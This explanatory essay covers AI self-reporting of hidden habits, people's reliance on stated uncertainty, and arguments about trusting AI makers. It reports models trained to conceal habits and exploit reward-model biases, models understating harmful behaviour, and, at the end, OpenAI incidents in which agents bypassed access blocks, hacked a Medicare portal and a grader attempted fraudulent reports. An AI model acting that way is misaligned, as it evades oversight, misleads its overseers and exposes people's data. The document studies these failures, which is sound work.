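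Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues. Each model has one of 14 worrying habits, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too much to users, and was trained further not to admit it. An AI investigator questions each model using a tool, then submits ten guesses about the habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead is modest, and a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses was right.

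A harder test used a model with 52 related habits. Researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second model that developers often use to score replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, its answers disclosed 2 of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. None of its answers disclosed the goal behind all the habits, which was to score well with the reward model. A developer who relied on these reports could correct 16 habits without addressing their common cause.

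The adapter also works less well on habits the starting model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench habits, using a version of the adapter without the fifth step. When they added the habits after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the reports named them correctly. When the starting model already had the habit, so that every copy shared it, 8% and 10% did. Without an adapter, none of the reports named either habit correctly. The lower accuracy on existing habits matters for social biases that a model picks up in pre-training, because every model fine-tuned from it may inherit them.

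Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new habits of the kinds used in training, the share of correct reports rose from 38% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

The main weakness is that the adapter often makes a model report a habit from the adapter's training when the model has none of those habits. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on Qwen3-14B models with seven hidden habits. The share of reports that were correct ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the habit. Where the method failed, more than 95% of the reports described a habit the model did not have.

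Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model from its own fine-tuning data. They run the model on those data and on ordinary prompts, calculate the average difference in its internal values, and train the adapter to reproduce that difference while the model answers questions about itself. A further adjustment stops the model from acting out the habit, for example by replying in French when it should say that it sometimes switches to French. The method detected all seven habits and produced about half as many invented ones. However, it requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders seldom have, and it covers only what the fine-tuning taught.

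### Telling grounded reports from lucky ones

When nobody can check a model's report about itself against its behaviour, it would help to know how the model produced the report. Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it comes from the same process as the behaviour. If a chatbot calls itself cautious because most chatbots are cautious, its report may be faithful without being grounded.

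The researchers looked for signs of grounding in the models that chose washing machines and other items. In the 32-billion-parameter model, information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier at the stage when its reports were accurate than at the stage when they were not. A network computes its layers in order, so the parts that put information into words may be able to use only what earlier layers supply.

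A second experiment supported this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the model to store the preferences in those layers.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same preferences and made good choices, but only one reported the preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of its adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

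This comparison does not require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could help with claims that nobody can check. For now, it can separate groups of models but cannot judge a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. The researchers also knew which reports were accurate, and each character's preferences consisted of only five numbers, while a social bias is probably more complex.

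### Why the results conflict

Most of the positive results concern habits that researchers deliberately trained into a model and that the starting model did not have. Blandfort and Pawar studied released models, whose tendencies came from their entire training. The adapter was less successful on habits already in the starting model, which suggests that this difference affects the results.

The studies also measure different abilities. On AuditBench, naming a habit is enough, while Blandfort and Pawar's main test requires a model to identify where the habit is stronger or weaker. A model that correctly says it often gives in to users would still score zero if it could not identify the subjects in which it does so most. Their near-zero correlation is therefore less damning than it looks, but the models also got the overall level wrong. Given a description of the situation, they understated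 their harmful behaviour by 19 points on average, and by 42 points on an evaluation of whether they would use forbidden tools under pressure.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for the gap. When a model answers one question, the network may contain information about that answer, and training can teach the model to report it. But no single run of the network contains a rate across thousands of situations. That rate depends on how the weights would respond to each situation, and ordinary training doesn't require the model to add up those responses.

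Atkinson and colleagues' results show that models can sometimes overcome this obstacle, because a character's preferences also apply across many choices and the largest model learned to state them. But the same five numbers determined every one of those choices. A bias in loan decisions may depend on names, postcodes, occupations and the wording of the application, with no single quantity inside the network that corresponds to "favours this group by ten points".

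The positive results are therefore most useful to developers who want to know what a round of fine-tuning has changed. Someone deciding whether to trust a released model usually wants to know about the kind of tendencies Blandfort and Pawar tested. On those, the models' self-reports were little better than a guess about AI in general.

### Self-preference

A model's biases can also depend on how its instructions describe it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names beside each word. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its pairings. When the researchers used the model through OpenAI's programming interface, where its instructions didn't include its name, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

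A one-line instruction restored or reversed the preference. The model favoured "GPT" in 94% of pairings when told it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told it was Gemini. The preference followed the name the model was given, regardless of which company had built it.

It also affected advice when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. Each came in two versions, one linked to the model's assigned identity and one to a rival. A job candidate, for example, praised one AI model and dismissed the other. The ratings favoured the version linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but they could change which of two similar candidates ranked higher.

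Lehr and colleagues repeated half of these tests with an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and the figure was 64.9%. They did not ask the models to describe the preference, and newer models may behave differently. Businesses often give a model a new name and their own instructions, so an accurate description of such a bias in one product could be wrong for another product built on the same model.

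### Asking a model to check itself

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking a language model that question after it has answered, a technique psychologists have used to improve human decisions. In one example, Hills asked ChatGPT-4o to assign 14 words to either Sara or John and to write nothing else. It gave Sara all seven words about home and family, and John all seven about work. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes.

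The reply shows that the model could recognise the stereotype once the list was in the conversation. Anyone who read the list could have done the same, so the reply is no evidence that the model can observe its own workings. Hills reports that the question gave similar results in more than ten runs of each example, but he did not measure how often the question makes a model doubt a fair answer. A model that always replied "Yes, I could be wrong" and listed some common biases would look just as perceptive in his examples.

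In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured what such prompts do inside four small models. They wrote phrases describing a person by twelve characteristics, including age, race and social class. They then used each model's internal values for the word "person" to calculate a score for how pleasant or unpleasant the word's associations were. In an unbiased model, changing "white" to "black" in a phrase would not change this score.

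Prompting the models to reconsider the phrase without relying on stereotypes reduced the overall variation by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but in every model the bias linked to some characteristics grew stronger. The change in internal values also appeared differently in the models' answers. Qwen2.5 switched from a biased option to a neutral one in 90% of cases, while Llama 3.1 refused questions about intelligence under one version of the prompt.

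Instructions against bias can also make decisions worse. *CogBias* (2026) reports their effect on several errors of judgment, averaged over three models. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 24.2% on questions about the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The paper suggests that the instructions may interfere with rules of thumb that work well in financial decisions. A user who adds such an instruction to every prompt could therefore reduce one error and worsen another.

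### Not knowing and not saying

When a model fails to mention a bias, it may lack information about the bias, or it may have that information but omit it. Better questions can help only in the second case.

The AuditBench models seem to be examples of the second case, since they were trained not to admit to their habits. Shenoy and colleagues also tested much smaller adapters. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter attached to one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small has little room to store information about hundreds of habits, so they conclude that the information was already in the models.

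Blandfort and Pawar tested whether released models were also concealing what they knew about their own behaviour. They used a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. Suppose a model gives an average count of 2.0 for a list of harmless behaviours, and 2.3 when the list also includes a harmful one. The difference implies a rate of 30% for the harmful behaviour, without the model reporting it directly. In preliminary tests on four evaluations, the implied rates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. If the models had known their rates and were only concealing them, the implied rates should have matched behaviour more closely, though Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

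A model can also leave things out when it describes work it has just done. For example, an agent might try to open a missing file, receive an error message, and then leave the error out of its report. The agent had the information, so an instruction to report every obstacle might be enough to get it to mention the error.

Such an instruction could work because the error message is part of the same session. The evidence of a gap in loan approvals is spread across thousands of separate conversations, which the model normally can't access when someone asks whether it discriminates. Even with the full record, a model that learned from a prejudiced lender's decisions might describe the gap as sound judgment.

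## How people respond to a model's stated uncertainty

Even an accurate report of a model's limits is useful only if people act on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what people do with its output. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a user rejects every answer that carries a warning and accepts the rest:

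| Warnings | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 30, of which 24 are on wrong answers | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| 30, placed at random | 49 | 9 | 58 |

Both sets of warnings lower the share of answers the user accepts from 100% to 70%, so an experiment that measures only how often people agree with a model cannot distinguish them. The random warnings leave the user worse off than no warnings would. Their harm increases with the model's accuracy and averages zero if the model is right half the time.

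### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, were right. Participants saw each question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the probabilities the model had computed. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

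In a second set of experiments, the models wrote explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, as they should, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

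The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. They then analyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, the participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This analysis only simulates a system whose wording always matches its confidence. People who used such a system might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

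Matching did not make the participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so "fairly sure" may have ranked above "pretty sure" by chance.

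### "I'm not sure, but"

People in those experiments had only the model's text to rely on. By contrast, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, let 404 participants use any source to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of those groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt.

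| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person doubt reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal version had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

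Randomly placed doubt helped, possibly because these participants could look things up, while the user in the first table could only accept or reject an answer. The first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. When the model gave a wrong answer without any doubt, they still got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw doubt. Seeing some doubt may have made them more careful in general, although this breakdown was exploratory.

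The group without AI was the most accurate because the AI was wrong so often. A system that was right 95% of the time would probably help people more, and there would be fewer errors for random doubt about its answers to prevent.

### Badly placed doubt

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when people have no easy way to check. In recorded puzzle games, a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 tried to pick it from 24 similar ones. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 participants and asked whether they would accept each move. Five groups judged the same moves with different information:

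| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

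The original messages did not help participants tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because participants could compare it with the instruction. Adding doubt helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add it, which no real system can do.

When doubt was based on the model's uncertainty, participants rejected many more right moves and only a few more wrong ones than with the description alone. That uncertainty was barely better than guessing for identifying wrong moves, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Some signals from language models on other tasks are much better, so doubt based on them might help. Participants also only said what they would do and did not play the game.

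More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or colours marking uncertain words.

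The coloured words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. The step-by-step scores reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked on the model's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The researchers suggest that a clear breakdown let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere, which would help only if the scores were reliable.

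Explaining a model's uncertainty may have little effect on how confident people are in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but an explanation of the uncertainty made no difference.

### Would users leave for a more confident system?

A chatbot could lose users by expressing doubt, even when the doubt is justified. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions. Competition would then favour systems that always answer, even if they were less accurate.

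The closest test is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which asked 599 people to rate 18 prepared answers on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were right and others false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 were refusals.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated refusals almost two points below the average for answers. They found false answers more satisfying than refusals even though they rated the false answers 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones.

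Participants rated answers from a system that occasionally refused to answer no more accurate than the same answers from a system that never refused. When the system refused twice, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9. When it refused four times, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

These results give more support to the first half of Xing's argument, that people dislike refusals, than to the second half, that they would leave. Participants did not choose between systems, and believing a false answer did them no harm. The refusals were also spread evenly across the questions, so they did not spare people the worst errors. Two refusals with explanations lowered average satisfaction across all 18 answers only from 3.4 to 3.2.

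Kim and colleagues found a similar drawback to expressing doubt. Participants' wish to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it expressed doubt in the first person, but did not fall when the wording was impersonal. The first-person wording also improved accuracy the most.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which suitably expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than too much or too little confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. A system may therefore lose users by making confident errors if people soon discover them, as when a program fails to run, but not if the errors go unnoticed.

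### The cost of checking

People check much less once they have an AI's answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants without AI searched the internet for 93% of questions, while those who saw AI answers that expressed no uncertainty searched for only 19%. Participants also checked less than they reported. Those with AI said they had used its links for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on one for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles, and one participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title agreed with it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

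Having an AI answer did not save participants time either. They averaged 2.1 minutes per question with the AI and 1.6 minutes without it. The questions were hard and the AI was often wrong, so this would not hold for every task, but reading and checking an answer can take longer than finding it directly.

A good confidence signal can reduce the time people spend checking for each error they find. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 10 of them wrong, and each check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. Checking every answer takes 400 minutes, or 40 minutes per error found. If 20 answers carry warnings and five of those are wrong, checking only those 20 takes 40 minutes, or 8 minutes per error found, but misses the other five errors.

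Checking a model's answers is harder for some people than for others. For *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the true rates are lower, and the survey did not measure the burden of checking. But the paper points out that expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and a shortage of local sources all make checking harder. Models also tend to have less training text about these regions, so users there may have more errors to catch.

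### What people say their trust rests on

Many people say they trust an AI because they can check it. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues asked 159 software developers to write part of a web application with user accounts. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The developers who used Gemini reported adopting a little over half of its suggestions on average.

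When asked why they trusted the suggestions, 41 developers said they could assess them using their own knowledge or other sources. Another 17 said the suggestions mostly worked, 12 mentioned Gemini's explanations, 10 its training data and six the company behind it. However, 24 developers said they had checked the suggestions because they did not trust them. Checking can therefore accompany either trust or mistrust, which is one reason to measure trust and reliance separately.

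Developers who were able to check the code still produced insecure programs. Jost and colleagues scored the working programs from 0 to 5, with one point for each common weakness avoided. The averages were 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. More than 90% of the programs in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user did not intend. Only four developers mentioned guarding against it. People who check code against their own knowledge will usually miss flaws they don't know to look for.

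Knowing about security weaknesses does not always lead engineers to guard against them when they use an AI assistant. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them program with an assistant. None included security requirements in their first request, even those who had just described the relevant weaknesses in the interview. They left security to the review stage, when they were also under time pressure, and trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code.

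Some developers in the Gemini study could not judge the suggestions. One trusted the code because they knew too little about security to tell whether it was insecure. Another reasoned that the paid version must produce good code.

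## The argument that trusting AI means trusting its makers

The developer who reasoned that paid Gemini must produce good code was judging Google, not the code. This may sound naive, but one argument holds that people who cannot check an answer have nothing else to go on:

1. The user cannot check the output.
2. The model's statement of confidence is itself a product of its training.
3. The maker chose the training data, the training method and the tests it published.
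4. Therefore, anyone who relies on the output relies on the maker's competence and honesty.

An advertiser who buys a hate-speech filter has to trust the seller. Checking the filter by hand costs too much, because someone would have to read 20,000 pages to find one that it missed. The filter's scores depend on how the seller trained it, and the seller also supplies the only accuracy figure.

The conclusion follows only if the advertiser has no evidence from anyone else. If another customer had tested the filter on its own pages and published the results, all three premises would still be true, but the advertiser would no longer have to take the seller's word. Users are therefore often in the situation the argument describes, but they can sometimes get out of it.

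### How far the premises hold

Users can easily check a sum or whether a program runs. They have more trouble checking an obscure fact or spotting a security flaw they have never heard of. Checking a sample helps if errors are common. Suppose the advertiser's staff read 300 random pages that the filter passed as harmless and find no hate speech. If 1% of the passed pages were hateful, a sample that size would include at least one of them 95% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But only one page in 1,000 was hateful before filtering, so a filter that blocked nothing would produce an equally clean sample 74% of the time.

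A model's stated confidence comes from its training, but that alone is no reason to dismiss it. A thermometer's reading also depends on how the manufacturer built it, and people can still trust it after checking it against another thermometer. The origin of a confidence score matters when nobody outside the company has compared the score with the right answers, because the company can change the score without changing the model's answers. The cat-or-dog classifier that was 95% confident in "cat" becomes 99.8% confident if its developer changes the temperature setting to 0.5. Developers can also inflate confidence unintentionally, as preference training did in the open models that Moon tested.

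A model's makers do not choose everything that shapes its output. Training text contains other people's mistakes, and a business that builds a product on a model adds its own instructions. Lehr and colleagues reversed GPT-4o's preference for its own name with one such instruction. Someone who uses a bank's chatbot therefore depends on the bank as well as the model's developer.

Makers do not control every test either, but they can mislead by choosing which results to publish, even if every figure is true. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in some field, and its maker tests it on 20 sets of 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 4 points, so if the maker publishes only the best of the 20, the published score will average about 87%.

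### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made a similar argument about ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. The compiler is a program too, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one. Thompson described how someone could exploit this:

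1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the program that checks passwords, and makes it accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler itself, and inserts both additions into every new version.
3. Build and install this compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source code.

The source code now looks clean, but any compiler that the corrupted compiler builds from it contains the back door and passes it on. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from software they did not write themselves. He suggested that it might matter more "to trust the people who wrote the software".

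David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure. A tester builds the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source code again, and compares the final product with the suspect compiler. If the two differ when they should be identical, something is wrong. The tester no longer has to trust whoever wrote the suspect compiler, but still has to trust that nobody has planted the same back door in both compilers.

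This remedy is hard to apply to a language model. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so it has no equivalent of readable source code. An outsider usually cannot repeat the training because the data are secret, and even a second run on the same data would normally produce different numbers.

### Whom to trust and whom to blame

Thompson's argument is about evidence that software is safe. Philosophers have also asked whether a machine is the kind of thing one can trust at all. Many distinguish trust from reliance. On Annette Baier's account, trust can end in betrayal, but reliance only in disappointment. For example, a driver relies on a car to start but trusts a friend to keep a secret.

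In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al (2023) argues that people should not apply the concept of trust to AI. By trusting someone, we let them know we are counting on them, which gives a trustworthy person an extra reason to act. In a summary of the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he points out that a viewer's trust does not improve YouTube's recommendations, and that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn does not change its next route. In his view, we rely on AI, but we should trust its developers and the people and institutions that use it, because they can respond to our trust and we can hold them responsible.

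Al does not restrict trust to humans, because dogs and institutions can also respond to being trusted. But he would not call a hospital trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust, even if its care were perfect.

Al limits his claim to narrow AI systems, and his examples are recommendations and navigation. Typing "I'm counting on you" can change a language model's answer, as any text in a prompt can, but this doesn't show that the model is responding to what is at stake. The small models Moon tested, for example, reacted far more to an instruction about reply format than to the confidence threshold in the prompt. Users' complaints can improve later versions of a model only if developers act on them, which supports Al's view.

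Al's position is compatible with having independent evidence about a system. A patient might know from outside tests that a diagnostic system is very accurate, and still have only the hospital and the developer to hold responsible if it fails. Having someone to blame makes a diagnosis more likely to be right only if that person is more careful because they could be blamed.

*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, by Purves, Sturm and Madock, describes a dilemma in existing accounts of trustworthy AI. If only full moral agents can be trustworthy, the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense, but if machines can be trustworthy merely by working well, trustworthiness is just reliability. The paper proposes treating an AI system as part of the institution around it. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts about the decisions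 it informs, and publicly provides evidence of both.

They apply this only to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm. For a lender, competence might mean predicting accurately who will repay. Responsiveness might mean no longer using postcodes once they turn out to stand in for race, and public evidence might include error rates for each group. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, likewise attribute trustworthiness to a network that includes people, not to the artefact alone.

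Requiring public evidence addresses the weakness in the original argument, because outsiders who can examine the evidence have less to take on faith. The requirement helps little if the institution chooses which evidence to publish, for example by releasing only the best of 20 test scores.

### When makers do not understand their models

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that trust in an AI's makers can justify relying on the AI. She starts from how scientists depend on each other. In a large project, nobody can check everything, and members often lack the expertise to check a colleague's part. They have to trust that colleagues are honest and have followed accepted procedures, and they need to be able to hold them accountable.

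When people cross a bridge, they trust its engineers and builders. Similarly, a scientist who does not understand an instrument can trust its designers because they understand it.

Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this chain. She uses Paul Humphreys's term "essential epistemic opacity" for a process so fast and complex that no human could know everything relevant about it. Such a system is a black box to its developers too, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it reaches a result. For example, researchers designed a small colourful patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster, and it is not entirely clear why the patch works. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled "toaster", but might miss a subtler error.

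Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Haiku, but when its researchers studied the model, they could trace only part of the circuit that makes it decline questions about unfamiliar names.

Even a user who fully trusts the maker's honesty needs to know how good its tests are, because an honest maker can report only what it has found. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous fault, and the maker tests for it and truthfully reports finding nothing. If the tests catch the fault 90% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2%. If they catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%.

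But Koskinen's standard may be too demanding. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a full explanation of how it works. They rely on clinical trials, and can hold the people who ran the trials responsible for running them properly. An AI developer could similarly take responsibility for its tests without being able to explain every computation. Koskinen replies to such arguments that test results show reliability but do not supply an accountable agent who understands the system.

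Her argument is also limited to cases where the AI's output is itself the justification for a claim. She agrees with Eamon Duede that scientists can safely use opaque AI to suggest hypotheses if they then justify those hypotheses without it.

### A record of reliability

Computational reliabilism accepts that nobody can see how an opaque system reaches its results. As Koskinen describes the position, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) hold that scientists can justifiably rely on a computer simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from four sources:

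- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what it should and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when conditions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present the argument that trusting AI means trusting its makers as the main rival to transparency, which tries to justify belief in an output by revealing how the system works. One of their objections is that transparency leads to a regress. A tool that explains a black box may be biased or wrong, so someone has to check it with another tool, which needs checking in turn. The regress ends only with a tool that people can inspect themselves or accept on faith. Probes and other confidence signals have the same problem unless somebody compares them with known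 answers.

If computational reliabilism is right, a user does not need to trust the makers. A hospital that compares 1,000 of a system's diagnoses with biopsy results has evidence about the system's accuracy, whatever the developer's motives were. The test cases would need to resemble the ones the hospital will see later. The white-dog classifier, for example, had an excellent record until it had to classify a white dog. An update to the model could also make the hospital's results obsolete. If the developer compiles the record and the hospital cannot examine the cases, the hospital is still relying on the developer.

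Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well, but objects that they do not distinguish trust from reliance or discuss who is responsible. This objection is about accountability, and is no reason to think that a system with a long and varied record of success will fail in the next similar case.

Durán and Pozzi also hold that trust requires both reliability and an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. They discuss a network that reportedly identified criminals from facial features with 95% accuracy. Even if the figure were right, a judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights. A record of accuracy can therefore justify a belief without justifying every decision based on it.

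### What a system is for

A maker might also be honest and competent and still build a system that does the wrong thing. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give an account that covers such cases. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. They distinguish two sources of functions:

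- A design function comes from the designer's intentions.
- An etiological function comes from a history of success that explains why things of that type still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept earlier animals alive.

A knife has the function of cutting both because its maker designed it to cut and because knives have a history of cutting successfully. If design and history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. They imagine a cancer-detection system designed to crash whenever it encounters a common kind of tumour. The system does what its designer intended, but it is untrustworthy because such systems exist to recognise tumours. On this account, the maker's intentions do not settle what the system ought to do, and a machine can be trustworthy without having goodwill or a conscience.

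Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts this result for diagnostic systems but finds the account hard to extend. YouTube's recommendation system survives because it keeps people watching and so earns advertising revenue. If this is its function, the account implies that the system is fully trustworthy as long as it keeps them watching, even with conspiracy videos. Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only systems whose function is to represent the world accurately. But then AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system whose function is to write useful programs, would not qualify either.

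The account also does not solve the user's practical problem. It explains what would make a cancer-detection system trustworthy, but a patient still needs evidence that a particular system recognises tumours, and that evidence may have to come from the maker.

### Two cases at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show what depending on a maker for such evidence means in practice. The company runs a public page about incidents in which its AI agents acted without authorisation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or publish them. The four newest entries were all from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

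In one of those four, an internal model got around a block on its access to a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another model, which graded the work automatically, did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In a separate incident on 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

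Faulty graders can also cause misconduct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a grader that misses cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. A maker can thus train a model to misbehave without meaning to, and then miss the misbehavior because it checks the model with the same kind of grader.

Publishing the incidents gave outsiders some reason to believe that OpenAI would admit to failures. But it can disclose only the incidents it has found, and readers cannot tell how many it has missed. OpenAI says it has since tightened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

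The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows how long such a discovery can take to reach the people affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
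| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded the breach. The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

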